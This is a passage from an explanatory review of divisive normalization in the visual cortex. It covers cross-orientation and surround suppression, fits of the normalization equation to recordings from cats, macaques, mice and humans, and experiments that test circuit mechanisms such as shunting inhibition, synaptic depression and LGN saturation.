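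The equation accounts less well for the effect of overall contrast. With the median constants from these fits, it predicts that the weights for two gratings of equal contrast fall from 0.86 at 6% contrast to 0.62 at 50%. Busse and colleagues found an average weight of 0.67 and no significant change with overall contrast. The weight at 6% is hard to measure because faint gratings evoke weak responses, so this mismatch is only weak evidence against the equation. An earlier study in tree shrews, which measured blood-related signals, also found weights that did not depend on contrast, but they were close to 0.5.

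Busse and colleagues then looked for the same competition in the local field potential, a slow voltage signal that an electrode picks up from many surrounding neurons and that mostly reflects activity below the threshold for firing. This signal can't separate neurons by their preferred orientation, so the team flickered the two gratings at different rates and measured the part of the signal that followed each. Adding a mask shifted the other grating's contrast curve to the right, and each grating suppressed the response to the other. The equation explained 98% of the variance. The team also recorded from awake people with scalp electrodes and estimated the part of the signal that came from V1. The equation explained 96% of the variance in that part, with a semi-saturation constant of 12% and an exponent of 1.4, compared with 13% and 1.5 in the cats.

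That agreement does not extend to every kind of signal. In *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures*, Das and Ray (2021) recorded from V1 in two awake monkeys with 25 contrast combinations. Suppression was weakest in spikes, stronger in the response to flicker, and strongest in gamma oscillations (rhythmic fluctuations at roughly 30 to 80 cycles per second). A population version of the equation could describe all three, but only with different pool weights and semi-saturation constants for each. Constants fitted to a field potential therefore depend on which signal is measured as well as on the neurons that produce it.

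### The same competition without a pool

Competition between gratings might begin before V1. LGN neurons respond to gratings of any orientation, and their responses level off as contrast rises. Suppose an LGN neuron's signal at local contrast $c$ is $c/(0.5+|c|)$, with negative values for dark. Along a light bar of a 50% grating, the signal is 0.5 everywhere. Adding an orthogonal 50% mask raises the local contrast to 100% at half the points along the bar and cancels it to zero at the other half. The signals become 0.67 and 0, which average 0.33. A V1 neuron that sums these signals loses a third of its input. If it squares that input, its response falls to 44% of its response to the grating alone.

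If the two gratings have contrasts of 12% and 50%, the same calculation shows that neurons preferring the weaker grating keep 10% of their response, while those preferring the stronger one keep 97%. This is close to winner-take-all competition, but it occurs without any V1 neuron inhibiting another.

Koch, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex*, put this idea into a fuller model that placed the compression in the retina. When they tested the model with the contrasts that Busse and colleagues had used, the stages before the cortex were enough to produce summation when the contrasts were similar and stronger suppression when they differed. Adding excitation between neighbouring V1 neurons completed the winner-take-all effect.

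The model still divides each neuron's response by the sum of that response and the output of an inhibitory neuron that responds to all orientations. Such an inhibitory neuron carries much the same information as an untuned pool. Koch and colleagues showed only that a pool of nearby orientation-selective neurons is unnecessary.

Koch and colleagues also found evidence against a normalization pool made up of close neighbours. In cat V1, neurons with similar preferred orientations cluster in patches, and the patches meet at points called pinwheel centres, where neurons with many different preferences lie side by side. Recording from 303 sites in six cats, they found stronger cross-orientation suppression inside the patches than near the pinwheel centres. If the pool consisted of close neighbours, suppression would be weaker inside the patches. The neighbours there all prefer the same grating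 as the neuron, so they would divide its response most when that grating appears alone, and an orthogonal mask would add little suppression.

This argument does not apply to Heeger's original pool, in which every orientation counts equally. Its problem is instead that it predicts equal suppression across the map unless the pool's influence varies from neuron to neuron.

Koch and colleagues found only a weak and inconsistent relation between a neuron's semi-saturation contrast and its suppression. If compression before the cortex caused both saturation and suppression, neurons that saturate at lower contrasts should also be the most suppressed. The normalization equation also implies this relation, but the expected effect is small. With an exponent of 2, adding a second grating to the first, each at 50% contrast, would reduce the response by 46% in a neuron with a semi-saturation constant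 of 20%, and by 38% in one with a constant of 40%. Ordinary variation between neurons could hide this difference.

Firing rates alone can't show where the division happens, because very different circuits can produce nearly the same curves. Carandini and colleagues acknowledged this about their own model. They recorded from outside the cells, so they had no direct proof that conductance rises with contrast, and they chose the formula linking conductance to the pool because it made the mathematics solvable. They based their case for a cortical origin on two other findings. LGN neurons in cats, and one class of them in monkeys, showed no such suppression, and a mask shown to one eye could suppress the response to a grating shown to the other. Signals from the two eyes first combine in the cortex, so saturation before that point can't explain the second finding. However, suppression is usually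 stronger when both gratings are shown to the same eye, so earlier stages may also contribute. Determining how much each stage contributes requires experiments that intervene in the circuit.

### Suppression from the surround

Cavanaugh and colleagues examined suppression from outside the receptive field in 352 V1 neurons from anaesthetized macaques. Large gratings reduced responses by an average of 38% from their peak. Among 106 neurons that fired enough at rest to allow the comparison, only two fell below their resting rate when a large grating appeared. Subtraction could easily push a neuron below its resting rate, but scaling down its response to the stimulus could not.

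In a stricter test, the team measured the contrast curves of 66 neurons for a central patch, with the surround at six different contrasts, and compared three descriptions of the surround's effect. The example neuron from the earlier calculations fires at 20, 50, 80 and 94 spikes per second at contrasts of 10, 20, 40 and 80%. If the surround halved the neuron's response gain, the responses would be 10, 25, 40 and 47. If it instead changed the contrast gain by doubling the semi-saturation constant, they would be 6, 20, 50 and 80. If it subtracted 20 spikes per second, they would be 0, 30, 60 and 74.

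Subtraction was the best description for fewer than a quarter of the neurons, but the average errors of the three models were close: 2.15 for response gain, 2.24 for contrast gain and 2.38 for subtraction. An error of about 1 would mean that the model missed by no more than the variability of the responses. Allowing both kinds of gain to change reduced the average error to 1.82.

These results favour division over subtraction, but not the standard equation in particular. That equation puts the surround's activity in the denominator alongside the semi-saturation constant, so it predicts a change in contrast gain. A change in response gain did slightly better. After the team allowed for the timing of responses, response gain was the better description for 13 of the 23 simple cells and contrast gain for the other 10.

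Another experiment gave the equation clearer support. For one neuron, Cavanaugh and colleagues presented a ring of grating between 1.3° and 2.7° across. Adding the ring to the best central patch lowered the response by 20%, but adding it to a larger ring that evoked no response on its own raised the response to about 30% of the neuron's maximum. More than half of the neurons they tested with rings had a zone that belonged to both the centre and the surround. A ratio can produce this reversal because light in this zone adds to both the numerator and the denominator, and which effect is larger depends on what else is on the screen.

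### Neurons that break the pattern

Some neurons respond more to a plaid than to either of its gratings. *The geometry of masking in neural populations* describes "plaid neurons" in mouse V1 that don't respond to single gratings but respond strongly when a second grating is superimposed, most of all at right angles. Guan and colleagues reported similar neurons in macaque V1 in 2020. The basic equation can't explain these neurons, because if neither grating provides any driving input, the numerator for the plaid is zero and so is the response. Adding a threshold might help, since a neuron that receives 8 units from each grating and needs 10 to fire would be silent for either one and active for both. But it would need weak input from two very different orientations, unlike the neurons that the linear model describes.

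Such neurons may have been rare in earlier recordings because of how experimenters chose their samples. Koch and colleagues found stronger responses to the plaid than to the preferred grating at only 6 of 303 sites, and in none of 61 individually identified neurons. But they included only sites that responded clearly to single gratings, and Das and Ray kept only electrodes that recorded enough spikes in response to a single grating. Both criteria would exclude a neuron that responds only to plaids, so these samples can't show how common plaid neurons are.

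Surround facilitation is another exception. Polat and colleagues reported in 1998 that patches of grating placed beyond a neuron's receptive field in cat V1 could raise its response to a faint central patch, although they lowered its response to a strong one. In the equation, a stimulus wholly outside the centre adds only to the denominator, so it should never raise the response. The basic equation therefore fails where the patches truly lie outside the centre. Some apparent facilitation, however, may come from placing the centre's boundary too close in, because small stimuli can miss the insensitive edges of a receptive field, as Cavanaugh and colleagues point out. In the earlier worked example, widening a 10% contrast grating from 1° to 2° raised the response from 17 to 22 spikes per second, while the same change at 40% contrast lowered it. An experimenter who had measured the field at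 high contrast would count the added ring as surround and report facilitation.

The amount of suppression also varies widely. Zayyad and colleagues measured it in mouse V1 with an index that is 0 when the plaid response equals the sum of the two grating responses and 0.33 when it equals their average. The median was 0.15, which corresponds to a plaid response of about 74% of the sum. The middle half of the neurons ranged from 60% to 94%. Surround suppression varies widely too, and was 10% or less in 45 of the 305 macaque neurons that Cavanaugh and colleagues analysed.

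### Whether the model can fit anything

Modellers could respond to each of these exceptions by adding parameters, such as a pool weight for every neuron, a threshold for plaid neurons, or a separate gain for the surround. Critics can reasonably ask whether any result could count against the model if modellers keep adding parameters to it.

Sawada and Petrov answer this charge with their rule that each neuron's constants stay fixed across stimuli. Their simulation software computes a firing rate from a still greyscale image. The simulations agreed qualitatively with experiments on the 30 phenomena, meaning that simulated curves rose, fell or shifted as the recorded ones did. Matching a curve's shape is easier than matching its values. Still images also leave out the timing effects that the basic equation predicts poorly.

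A better answer to the charge is a prediction that could fail. The one that Sawada and Petrov derived from the neuron's resting activity can be made quantitative. Take a neuron whose driving input includes a constant baseline $\beta$, with an exponent of 2:

$$R=\gamma\,\frac{(c+\beta)^2}{\sigma^2+c^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the response peaks at a contrast of $\sigma^2/\beta$ and falls beyond it. On a blank screen the neuron fires at $R_0=\gamma\beta^2/\sigma^2$. Combining the two gives

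$$c_{\text{peak}}=\sigma\sqrt{\gamma/R_0}$$

The resting rate therefore determines the contrast above which the response should fall. With $\gamma=100$ and $\sigma=20\%$, a neuron that rests at 25 spikes per second should peak at 40% contrast, and one that rests at 4 should peak at exactly 100%. One that rests at 1 should never show a fall, because its peak would be at 200% and contrast cannot exceed 100%. Resting activity should also make inhibitory regions visible, since light there can lower firing only if the neuron is already active. A neuron with a high resting rate but no fall in its response, or with a fall but no inhibitory regions, would contradict this version of the model.

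Some neurons' responses fall at high contrast. Camillo and colleagues saw a few in mice, and Li and Creutzfeldt had described such neurons in 1984. These findings confirm only one part of the prediction, which also requires the same simple cells to have inhibitory regions and tuning for bar width that broadens at low contrast. Sawada and Petrov derived that link from mathematics and simulations and reported no new recordings to test it.

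## Predicting responses to natural images and brain scans

Extra parameters are less of a worry when researchers test a model on responses they didn't use to fit it. They fit the model to a neuron's responses to most of the images, then compare its predictions for the remaining images with the neuron's actual responses. A parameter that captured only chance variation in the first set will tend to worsen predictions for the second.

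Natural images are a harder test than gratings. A grating has one orientation, one bar width and one contrast, while a photograph of a branch contains many orientations and widths, at contrasts that vary from place to place. To predict the response to the photograph, a model needs both the right driving input and the right normalization pool.

### Measuring success with noisy neurons

A V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time it sees the same image, so even a perfect model would miss. Researchers estimate this noise by repeating images and measuring how much the responses to each one vary. If $V$ is the total variance of a neuron's responses, $N$ the variance due to noise and $E$ the model's mean squared error on held-out images, the share of explainable variance that the model explains is

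$$1-\frac{E-N}{V-N}$$

Suppose $V$ is 10 and $N$ is 7, so 3 units of variance depend on the image. A model with an error of 8.5 leaves 1.5 of those 3 units unexplained and scores 50%. A perfect model would have an error of 7 and score 100%, while a model that always predicts the neuron's average response would score 0%.

Those numbers are realistic. In the recordings behind *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, the images accounted for 28.5% of the variance in the average neuron's spike counts, so a score of 50% means predicting roughly 14% of the total variance.

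### A pool learned from macaque V1

Max Burg and colleagues fitted both the filters and the normalization pool of their model to recordings from 166 neurons in two awake monkeys. The monkeys saw 7,250 greyscale images, including 1,450 photographs and synthetic textures derived from them. Each image was shown for 60 milliseconds, and a fifth of the images were held out for testing.

The model applies 32 small filters at every position in the image. It puts their rectified outputs through the normalization equation, in which each filter has its own weights on all 32. That makes 1,024 pool weights, all learned from the recordings. Each neuron's predicted response is a weighted sum of the normalized outputs. The weights in this sum can't be negative, so the sum itself can't create suppression.

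| Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear model | 16.3% |
| Learned filters, no division | 46.6% |
| Learned filters, untuned pool | 48.9% |
| Learned filters, learned pool | 49.6% |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 52.3% |

The linear-nonlinear model, a weighted sum followed by an output curve, does badly mainly because it can't describe complex cells. These V1 neurons respond to their preferred orientation wherever the light and dark bars fall, and a model can imitate them by combining the outputs of several filters. The convolutional network passes the outputs of its filters through further layers of filters, with no division built in. Burg and colleagues also report that their model outperformed one based on wavelets, a fixed set of filters of different orientations and sizes.

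Division adds at most 3 points of accuracy, a small gain for a supposedly fundamental computation, but it changes the models' behaviour more than that gain suggests. When the team showed the fitted models small patches of grating, an orthogonal mask reduced the response by more than 10% in half the neurons of the model with the learned pool, but in almost none of the neurons of the model without division. Few photographs resemble a plaid, so a model can get this cross-orientation suppression wrong and lose little accuracy. The convolutional network reproduced the suppression in fewer neurons yet predicted responses better, so V1 neurons must also do something that filters, pooling and division leave out.

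The learned weights contradicted the standard untuned pool. Filters whose preferred orientations lay within 45° of a given filter's own supplied 1.5 times as much of its divisor as the other oriented filters did. Those within 10° supplied 2.3 times as much as those near right angles, though the orthogonal filters still contributed. If neurons preferring the mask had a weight of 1/2.3 in the earlier worked example, the 40% mask would cut the response from 50 spikes per second to 27, compared with 17 for an untuned pool.

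A pool that weighted every filter equally gave 2.3 of the 3 points of improvement, and learning the weights added the other 0.7. That additional gain was statistically significant across neurons, and the learned weights varied systematically with orientation, which noise in the fit would not explain.

Experiments with gratings could easily have missed a preference this mild, because a mask near the neuron's preferred orientation also excites the neuron, which hides some of the suppression. Even so, in a cat study that Burg and colleagues review, 3 of 14 neurons showed stronger suppression from masks near their preferred orientation. Carandini and colleagues had also tried a tuned pool on their macaque data, but it improved the fits only marginally, and they considered the result inconclusive.

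### When the surround counts

Burg and colleagues used images about the size of the receptive field, and their fitted model shows almost no surround suppression. Photographs that extend beyond the receptive field also raise the question of whether the divisor should always include the surround.

In the standard equation it does. Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz (2012), in *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics*, proposed instead that a surround should affect a neuron only to the extent that its content is statistically dependent on the content of the centre. Two patches of the same gravel path tend to have high or low contrast together, so one patch helps to predict the other. A patch of path and a patch of sky have no such link. In simplified form, with $E_c$ and $E_s$ for the contrast picked up by filters in the centre and surround,

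$$R=\gamma\,\frac{E_c}{\sigma+E_c+qE_s}$$

where $q$ is 1 if the model judges the image homogeneous, meaning that centre and surround are alike in this sense, and 0 if it judges it heterogeneous. With $\gamma=100$, $\sigma=20$ and both contrasts at 40, the response is 40 spikes per second for a homogeneous image and 67 for a heterogeneous one.

Ruben Coen-Cagli, Adam Kohn and Odelia Schwartz compared the standard and flexible models on 126 macaque V1 neurons (Schwartz, 2015, *Flexible Gating of Contextual Influences in Natural Vision*). They measured how each neuron's response changed when a natural image grew to cover the surround. Some large images nearly silenced a neuron, while others hardly affected the same neuron. The standard model predicted these differences poorly and tended to overestimate suppression by heterogeneous images. The flexible model predicted them better. Homogeneous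 images suppressed most neurons more than heterogeneous images did.

The rule for judging images came from a database of photographs, so the team could not adjust it to suit the neurons. Turning the surround off for a random selection of images gave no improvement over the standard model. Giving the standard model a surround tuned to the neuron's orientation, or separate weights for different parts of the surround, did not close the gap. The standard model seems to fall short because its weights are fixed, however they are chosen.

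Another experiment kept the centre of each photograph and scrambled the surround, preserving its overall mix of orientations and bar widths but not their arrangement. On average, large images evoked 34% of the response to the centre alone when the surround was intact, and 82% when it was scrambled. A pool that only adds up contrast should have divided the response by a similar amount in both cases. When the team made centre and surround less alike in steps, for example by rotating the surround, suppression weakened gradually. The gate therefore seems to change by degrees, whereas in the equation it is either on or off.

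Other experiments complicate the idea that similarity always brings suppression. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* reports that in V2, the next visual area, naturalistic textures seemed to drive the centre more, and give the surround less relative influence, than noise with the same mix of orientations and bar widths. The V1 stimuli were different, with a scrambled surround enclosing an intact centre, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a rule that natural structure strengthens suppression would fail in V2.

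In *Statistics of natural scenes shape contextual modulation in the visual cortex*, Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues used networks trained on recordings from mouse V1 to design surrounds that would raise or lower a neuron's response, then confirmed the effects in live animals. In a 2023 preprint of the work, they reported that surrounds tended to raise responses when they continued the central pattern as natural scenes do, and lowered them when they broke it. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if similar surrounds suppress responses. It is unclear whether the discrepancy comes from the species, the stimuli or the definition of similarity.

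### Curves, gratings and blood flow

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) lets researchers test the model in people without surgery. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. It measures one value for each voxel, a small block of brain containing many thousands of neurons.

For *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3*, Zeming Fang and colleagues analysed brain scans of four people, two of them from an earlier study, who each viewed between 39 and 50 patterns. Some patterns were gratings, and others, called snakes, were curved contours with similar contrast and line width. Snakes evoked about twice as much signal as gratings in visual areas V1, V2 and V3.

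A normalization pool that isn't tuned for orientation can't produce this difference between gratings and snakes. Suppose a population has eight groups of neurons, each preferring a different orientation, and each pattern supplies 40 units of contrast energy in total. A grating puts all 40 into one group, while snakes put 5 into each. With an untuned pool and a constant of 30 in the denominator, the summed response is 40/(30 + 40), or 0.57, for both patterns. If each group is divided only by energy at its own orientation, the summed response is still 0.57 for the grating but doubles to 8 × 5/(30 + 5), or 1.14, for the snakes. At a tenth of the energy, the tuned pools give nearly equal responses of 0.12 and 0.13.

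Fang and colleagues fitted a less extreme model that keeps an untuned pool at each location and tunes only the contribution from nearby locations. It predicted the doubling and the steeper rise of the snake signal with contrast, which the team had not designed it to explain. Across all the patterns, people and areas, it accounted for 55% to 77% of the variance in held-out tests. The untuned model also had three free parameters but did much worse, especially in V2 and V3.

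A second model, which divides by the standard deviation of energy across orientations, worked nearly as well. That standard deviation is zero when every orientation has equal energy and large for a grating. The model also reproduces Cavanaugh and colleagues' finding in single macaque neurons that suppression is often strongest when the surround matches the grating in the centre, even if the neuron prefers a different grating. With a fixed-tuning pool, suppression is strongest when the surround has the neuron's preferred orientation, whatever is in the centre. The relation between centre and surround also affected suppression in the macaque experiments with photographs.

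Blood flow probably didn't cause the doubling, because electrodes on the surface of the human brain recorded the same difference between snakes and gratings. The averaging is a bigger limitation, because Fang and colleagues fitted the mean signal of each whole visual area and used patterns that looked much the same everywhere. Changing the size of the surround in the model therefore made little difference, so the data can't show how far the pool extends. They also can't show whether neurons divide one another's responses or each neuron's response levels off by itself, since a neuron whose receptive field covers several contours could respond more to snakes either way.

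### One equation for several visual areas

Other imaging studies vary the stimulus's position instead of its content. People watch a bar move across the screen, and researchers work out which part of the visual field drives each voxel. Modellers had used separate equations for voxels that show surround suppression and for voxels whose signal levels off as the bar covers more of their receptive field.

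In 2021 Marco Aqil, Tomas Knapen and Serge Dumoulin replaced both with a single normalization model in *Divisive normalization unifies disparate response signatures throughout the human visual hierarchy*. Its equation is

$$R=\frac{aC+b}{cS+d}-\frac{b}{d}$$

$C$ is the overlap between the bar and a narrow central region, $S$ is its overlap with a wider region, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are constants fitted to each voxel. Subtracting $b/d$ makes the response to a blank screen zero. If $b$ is zero, the equation reduces to a ratio that levels off as the bar covers more of both regions. If $b$ is large, a bar that touches only the wider region increases only the denominator and pushes the signal below its resting level. The same equation can therefore describe both kinds of voxel and those in between.

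Aqil and colleagues found that the normalization model predicted signals from a high-field scanner better than earlier models, and that its constants differed systematically across visual areas. Proponents of a canonical computation would expect this pattern. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because the bar stimuli don't probe orientation tuning, and constants fitted to a pooled signal need not match those of single neurons.

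Ahn, Gross and Merriam (2026), in *Normalization based population receptive field model captures fMRI response changes*, gave this type of model a more demanding test by using bars of three widths. A wider bar activates more of the pool, so suppression should change predictably. They report that it did and that their normalization model captured the change. In natural scenes, however, the relevant kind of context varies between areas. *Distinct Mechanisms of Contextual Modulation for Dynamic Natural Scenes* reports that responses in human V1 depended on low-level similarity between centre and surround, whereas responses in scene-selective areas depended on whether the categories of the two were related.

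### Suppression by particular features

If an untuned pool divides a neuron's response, images of equal contrast should all produce about the same divisor. The images that excite the neuron least would then have in common only that they lack its preferred feature.

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, looked for those images. They trained networks on recordings from macaque V1 and V4, an area further along the visual pathway, and used the networks to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs with matched contrast. They focused on neurons that fire steadily at rest, since a silent neuron can't show suppression. In 281 of 315 such V1 neurons, the least effective images resembled one another more than randomly chosen images did. Neurons in mouse visual cortex also had coherent sets of least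 effective images.

This is evidence against purely blanket suppression, but it doesn't show that the pool is the one Burg and colleagues found. The suppressive images differed from the preferred ones in orientation, bar width and texture, and a pool dominated by similar neurons would not obviously respond strongly to them. Their effect could also come from subtraction rather than division. Most of the evidence is predicted responses, although the team checked the networks against recorded V1 responses to 75 test images. The images predicted to be least effective tended to reduce the firing of these neurons below its resting rate.

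Good predictions alone rarely show which kind of inhibition neurons use. In *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) added either subtraction or division to a network that predicted the responses of mouse V1 neurons to natural images. Their division has the same form as the equation of Aqil and colleagues. It divides each filter's output only by a blurred copy of itself, so the normalization pool extends across space but not across orientations. In the main comparison, division left accuracy about the same and subtraction raised it slightly.

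Both additions made surround suppression more common among the model's neurons, and subtraction had the larger effect. The results for cross-orientation suppression were less consistent. Deng and colleagues conclude that neither operation helps the network learn it, but in their main comparison division increased the share of neurons that showed it. Batch normalization, a standard machine-learning step that rescales each filter's output separately, also increased that share, so a fitted network can evidently show cross-orientation suppression without an explicit pool across orientations.

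### How much of the original pool survives

Heeger's equal weighting still works reasonably well inside the receptive field. In the macaque recordings, it predicted responses nearly as well as learned weights did, using one pool weight per filter instead of 32. A researcher predicting a typical neuron's response to a plaid would lose little accuracy by keeping equal weights.

Outside the receptive field, equal weighting is much harder to defend. It does not account for a twofold difference in the human scans, and giving the surround a fixed preference for certain orientations did not explain how macaque neurons respond to photographs. Timing may also matter. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1* shows one neuron with untuned surround suppression from about 50 milliseconds and another with tuned suppression at 75 to 100 milliseconds.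 An experiment that counts spikes over the whole response would combine the two effects. Fang and colleagues note that researchers still do not agree on which neurons belong to the pool or how much weight each one has.

Changing the pool weights leaves the equation intact, and efficient coding theorists had already predicted that the weights would be unequal. Including the surround for some images but not others is a bigger revision, because it breaks Sawada and Petrov's rule that each neuron's constants stay fixed. The flexible model remains testable only because the rule for changing the surround's weight was set in advance, using photographs alone.

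## Experiments that intervene in the circuit

To find out which circuit performs the division, experimenters record voltages and currents inside single neurons, block particular chemical signals with drugs, and make chosen neurons sensitive to light so that they can switch them on or off (optogenetics).

Most of these experiments concern synapses, the contacts where one neuron releases a chemical that opens channels in the membrane of another. Excitatory synapses push the receiving neuron's voltage up towards its firing threshold, and inhibitory synapses hold it down. Most inhibition in the cortex comes from interneurons, which connect mainly with nearby neurons and release the chemical GABA.

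### A leak in the membrane

The first candidate for the divider was shunting inhibition, which could produce the leak in Carandini and colleagues' 1997 model. Some of the channels that GABA opens pass almost no current while a neuron is at rest, so opening them barely changes its voltage. But they give incoming current another way out of the cell, and the same excitation then moves the voltage less. If $V$ is the voltage above rest, $E$ is the level at which excitatory channels stop passing current, and each $g$ is the conductance of one set of channels, the voltage settles at

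$$V=\frac{g_{\mathrm{exc}}\,E}{g_{\mathrm{rest}}+g_{\mathrm{exc}}+g_{\mathrm{inh}}}$$

Interneurons that respond to every orientation could make $g_{\mathrm{inh}}$ follow the activity of the normalization pool.

The leak would have to be large. In the earlier worked example, a 40% mask lowers a neuron's firing from 50 to 17 spikes per second, a factor of three. If firing follows the square of the voltage, total conductance must rise by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 73%. Because an untuned pool responds equally to every orientation, an orthogonal grating shown alone should make the membrane as leaky as the preferred grating does.

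Recordings from inside cat V1 neurons contradict this. *Inhibition, Spike Threshold, and Stimulus Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex* (Priebe and Ferster, 2008) reports that the preferred stimulus raises a neuron's conductance by 100% or more, while an orthogonal stimulus rarely raises it by more than 25% and usually raises it by far less. Even a 25% rise would reduce the squared voltage by only 36%, but masks can almost abolish the response to a faint grating.

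The evidence from timing is harder to interpret. Shunting correctly predicts that V1 responses come earlier as contrast rises, but doubling the conductance of a membrane that takes 20 milliseconds to settle shortens that time by only 10 milliseconds. In the cat recordings, V1 responses sped up by over 25 milliseconds more than LGN responses. Shunting may explain part of that difference, but probably not all.

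An extra leak in a neuron's membrane can divide its voltage without dividing its firing rate. Gary Holt and Christof Koch showed in 1997 that in model neurons the leak subtracts from the firing rate instead. Each spike resets the voltage, so a firing neuron's average voltage stays below threshold however strong its input, and the leak drains a roughly fixed current. Noisy input, which real neurons receive all the time, can make the effect closer to division.

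Inhibition can divide neural responses in a living cortex. Ingram, King and Crowder (2019), in *Divisive Inhibition Prevails During Simultaneous Optogenetic Activation of All Interneuron Subtypes*, used light to activate every type of interneuron in mouse V1 at once. This consistently divided the responses of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. To find out whether inhibition also divides responses when a mask appears, experimenters have to remove the inhibition.

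### Taking inhibition away

Early drug experiments seemed to support the inhibitory account. In 1987 Morrone and colleagues found that blocking GABA-A receptors, the channels responsible for fast inhibition, weakened cross-orientation suppression in voltage signals recorded from visual cortex. However, Priebe and Ferster point out that bicuculline, a common blocker of these receptors, also excites neurons directly by closing a type of potassium channel.

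Katzner, Busse and Carandini repeated the test in 2011 with gabazine, a more selective blocker, applied close to the neurons they were recording in cat V1. The neurons fired more strongly, but their responses still levelled off at about the same contrasts, and masks suppressed them as much as before. In the equation, the drug raised $\gamma$ but didn't change $\sigma$ or the pool weights. This is hard to reconcile with a shunt through GABA-A channels on the recorded neuron. It doesn't exclude inhibition that acts on neurons the drug didn't reach, or that works through slower GABA receptors.

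An experiment in auditory cortex gave a similar result. Neurons there become less sensitive when sounds vary over a wide range of loudness, much as V1 neurons do when contrast is high. In *Contrast gain control occurs independently of both parvalbumin-positive interneuron activity and shunting*, experimenters used light to suppress parvalbumin interneurons, a common type that strongly inhibits pyramidal neurons. The recorded neurons became more sensitive overall, but their sensitivity still fell by the usual amount when the range of loudness widened.

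In 2006, Priebe and Ferster measured the mask's effect more directly by recording the excitation and inhibition that single neurons in cat V1 receive. Adding the mask to the preferred grating reduced both, whereas inhibition should have increased if the mask worked by recruiting it. A V1 neuron usually receives the strongest inhibition at its own preferred orientation, so the mask probably reduces input to the interneurons responsible in much the same way as it reduces input to the neuron itself. The drop in excitation still has to be explained.

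### Tired synapses

The LGN is a likely place to look for the source of cross-orientation suppression, because the suppression behaves more like LGN neurons than V1 neurons. Masks that drift at more than 20 cycles per second still suppress responses, although most V1 neurons can't follow such fast gratings. Prolonged viewing of a grating weakens V1 responses to it but leaves both LGN responses and the suppression largely intact. In several cat experiments, a mask shown to one eye had little effect on the response to a grating shown to the other, as expected if most of the suppression arises before signals from the two eyes combine.

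In 2002 Freeman and colleagues proposed that the mask tires the synapses between the LGN and V1, an effect called synaptic depression. A mask of any orientation makes LGN neurons fire more, which uses up the chemical supply at the same synapses that carry the response to the preferred grating. Suppose each spike releases a fraction $u$ of the supply, which refills with a time constant $\tau$. At a steady firing rate $r$, the synapse transmits a signal proportional to

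$$\frac{u\,r}{1+u\tau r}$$

which is itself a division. With $u=0.5$ and $\tau=0.2$ seconds, the supply falls to a half at 10 spikes per second and to a quarter at 30. A mask that triples an LGN neuron's firing from 10 to 30 therefore halves the effect of each spike.

If synaptic depression causes cross-orientation suppression, the suppression should fade only as fast as the synapses recover. *Origins of Cross-Orientation Suppression in the Visual Cortex* (2006) reports that neurons recover from suppression faster than this. Priebe and Ferster add that depression at these synapses may be too weak to produce strong suppression.

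### Saturation, rectification and threshold

Priebe and Ferster trace the lost excitation to saturation and rectification in the LGN. The threshold of the V1 neuron then magnifies the loss.

In a simple example, two LGN neurons, A and B, lie in the row that feeds a V1 neuron, and each fires 10 spikes per second at rest. The bars of the preferred grating lie along the row, so as the grating drifts, their rates rise and fall together between 0 and 20, and their sum swings between 0 and 40. The bars of the mask cross the row, and when a light bar covers A, a dark bar covers B. One rate then rises as the other falls, and the sum stays at 20. If the V1 neuron fires only when the sum exceeds 28, it responds to the preferred grating but not to the mask.

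Now the two gratings appear together, with equal contrast and speed. At A, light bars always coincide with light bars and dark with dark, which doubles the local contrast. At B, the gratings always cancel, so B stays at 10. If LGN neurons were linear, A would swing between −10 and 30, and the sum would still run from 0 to 40, so the mask would have no effect. But rectification keeps A from falling below zero, and saturation keeps its peak below 30, say at 23.

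| LGN neurons | Summed input, grating alone | Summed input, grating with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 |
| Rectified | 0 to 40 | 10 to 40 |
| Rectified and saturating | 0 to 40 | 10 to 33 |

The mask lowers the input's peak by about a third, from 20 above its resting level to 13. The V1 neuron responds only to the part more than 8 above the resting level, which shrinks from 12 to 5, so its firing falls by more than half. In the 2006 recordings, too, spikes were suppressed almost twice as much as the synaptic input.

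This feedforward account includes neither a normalization pool nor inhibition. It also explains why inhibition falls when the mask appears, since interneurons with input from similar rows of LGN neurons would lose excitation too.

### Masks with the cortex silenced

If the feedforward account is right, masking should survive in the input to V1 even when V1 itself is silent. Barbera, Priebe and Glickfeld (2022), in *Feedforward mechanisms of cross-orientation interactions in mouse V1*, tested this in mice. They began by measuring how strongly masks affect a large population, using calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires. For responses $P$ to the plaid, $T$ to the preferred grating and $M$ to the mask, their masking index is

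$$\frac{P-(T+M)}{P+(T+M)}$$

Negative values mean that the response to the plaid is smaller than the sum of the separate responses. The mean across 1,426 pyramidal neurons in awake mice was −0.44, which corresponds to a plaid response of about 39% of the sum. Some neurons had positive values.

The orientation of the gratings made a large difference. When the team turned both gratings 45° away from the neuron's preferred orientation, the mean index was −0.15, which corresponds to a response of about 74% of the sum. The median that Zayyad and colleagues measured in mouse V1 corresponds to the same percentage. Laboratories may therefore disagree about the strength of normalization partly because they align their gratings differently with the neurons' preferred orientations.

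Barbera and colleagues then weakened the cortex in two ways. In one experiment, mice watched the mask for two minutes before the test. Neurons that preferred the mask almost entirely stopped responding to it, so a pool of V1 neurons would have lost much of its activity. Neurons that the mask had suppressed remained suppressed, but their mean index moved from −0.61 to −0.37. Some of that shift would occur even if the circuit had not changed, because the team had grouped the neurons by a noisy first measurement, and extreme values tend to be less extreme the second time. The rest could reflect a modest cortical contribution or side effects of the long exposure.

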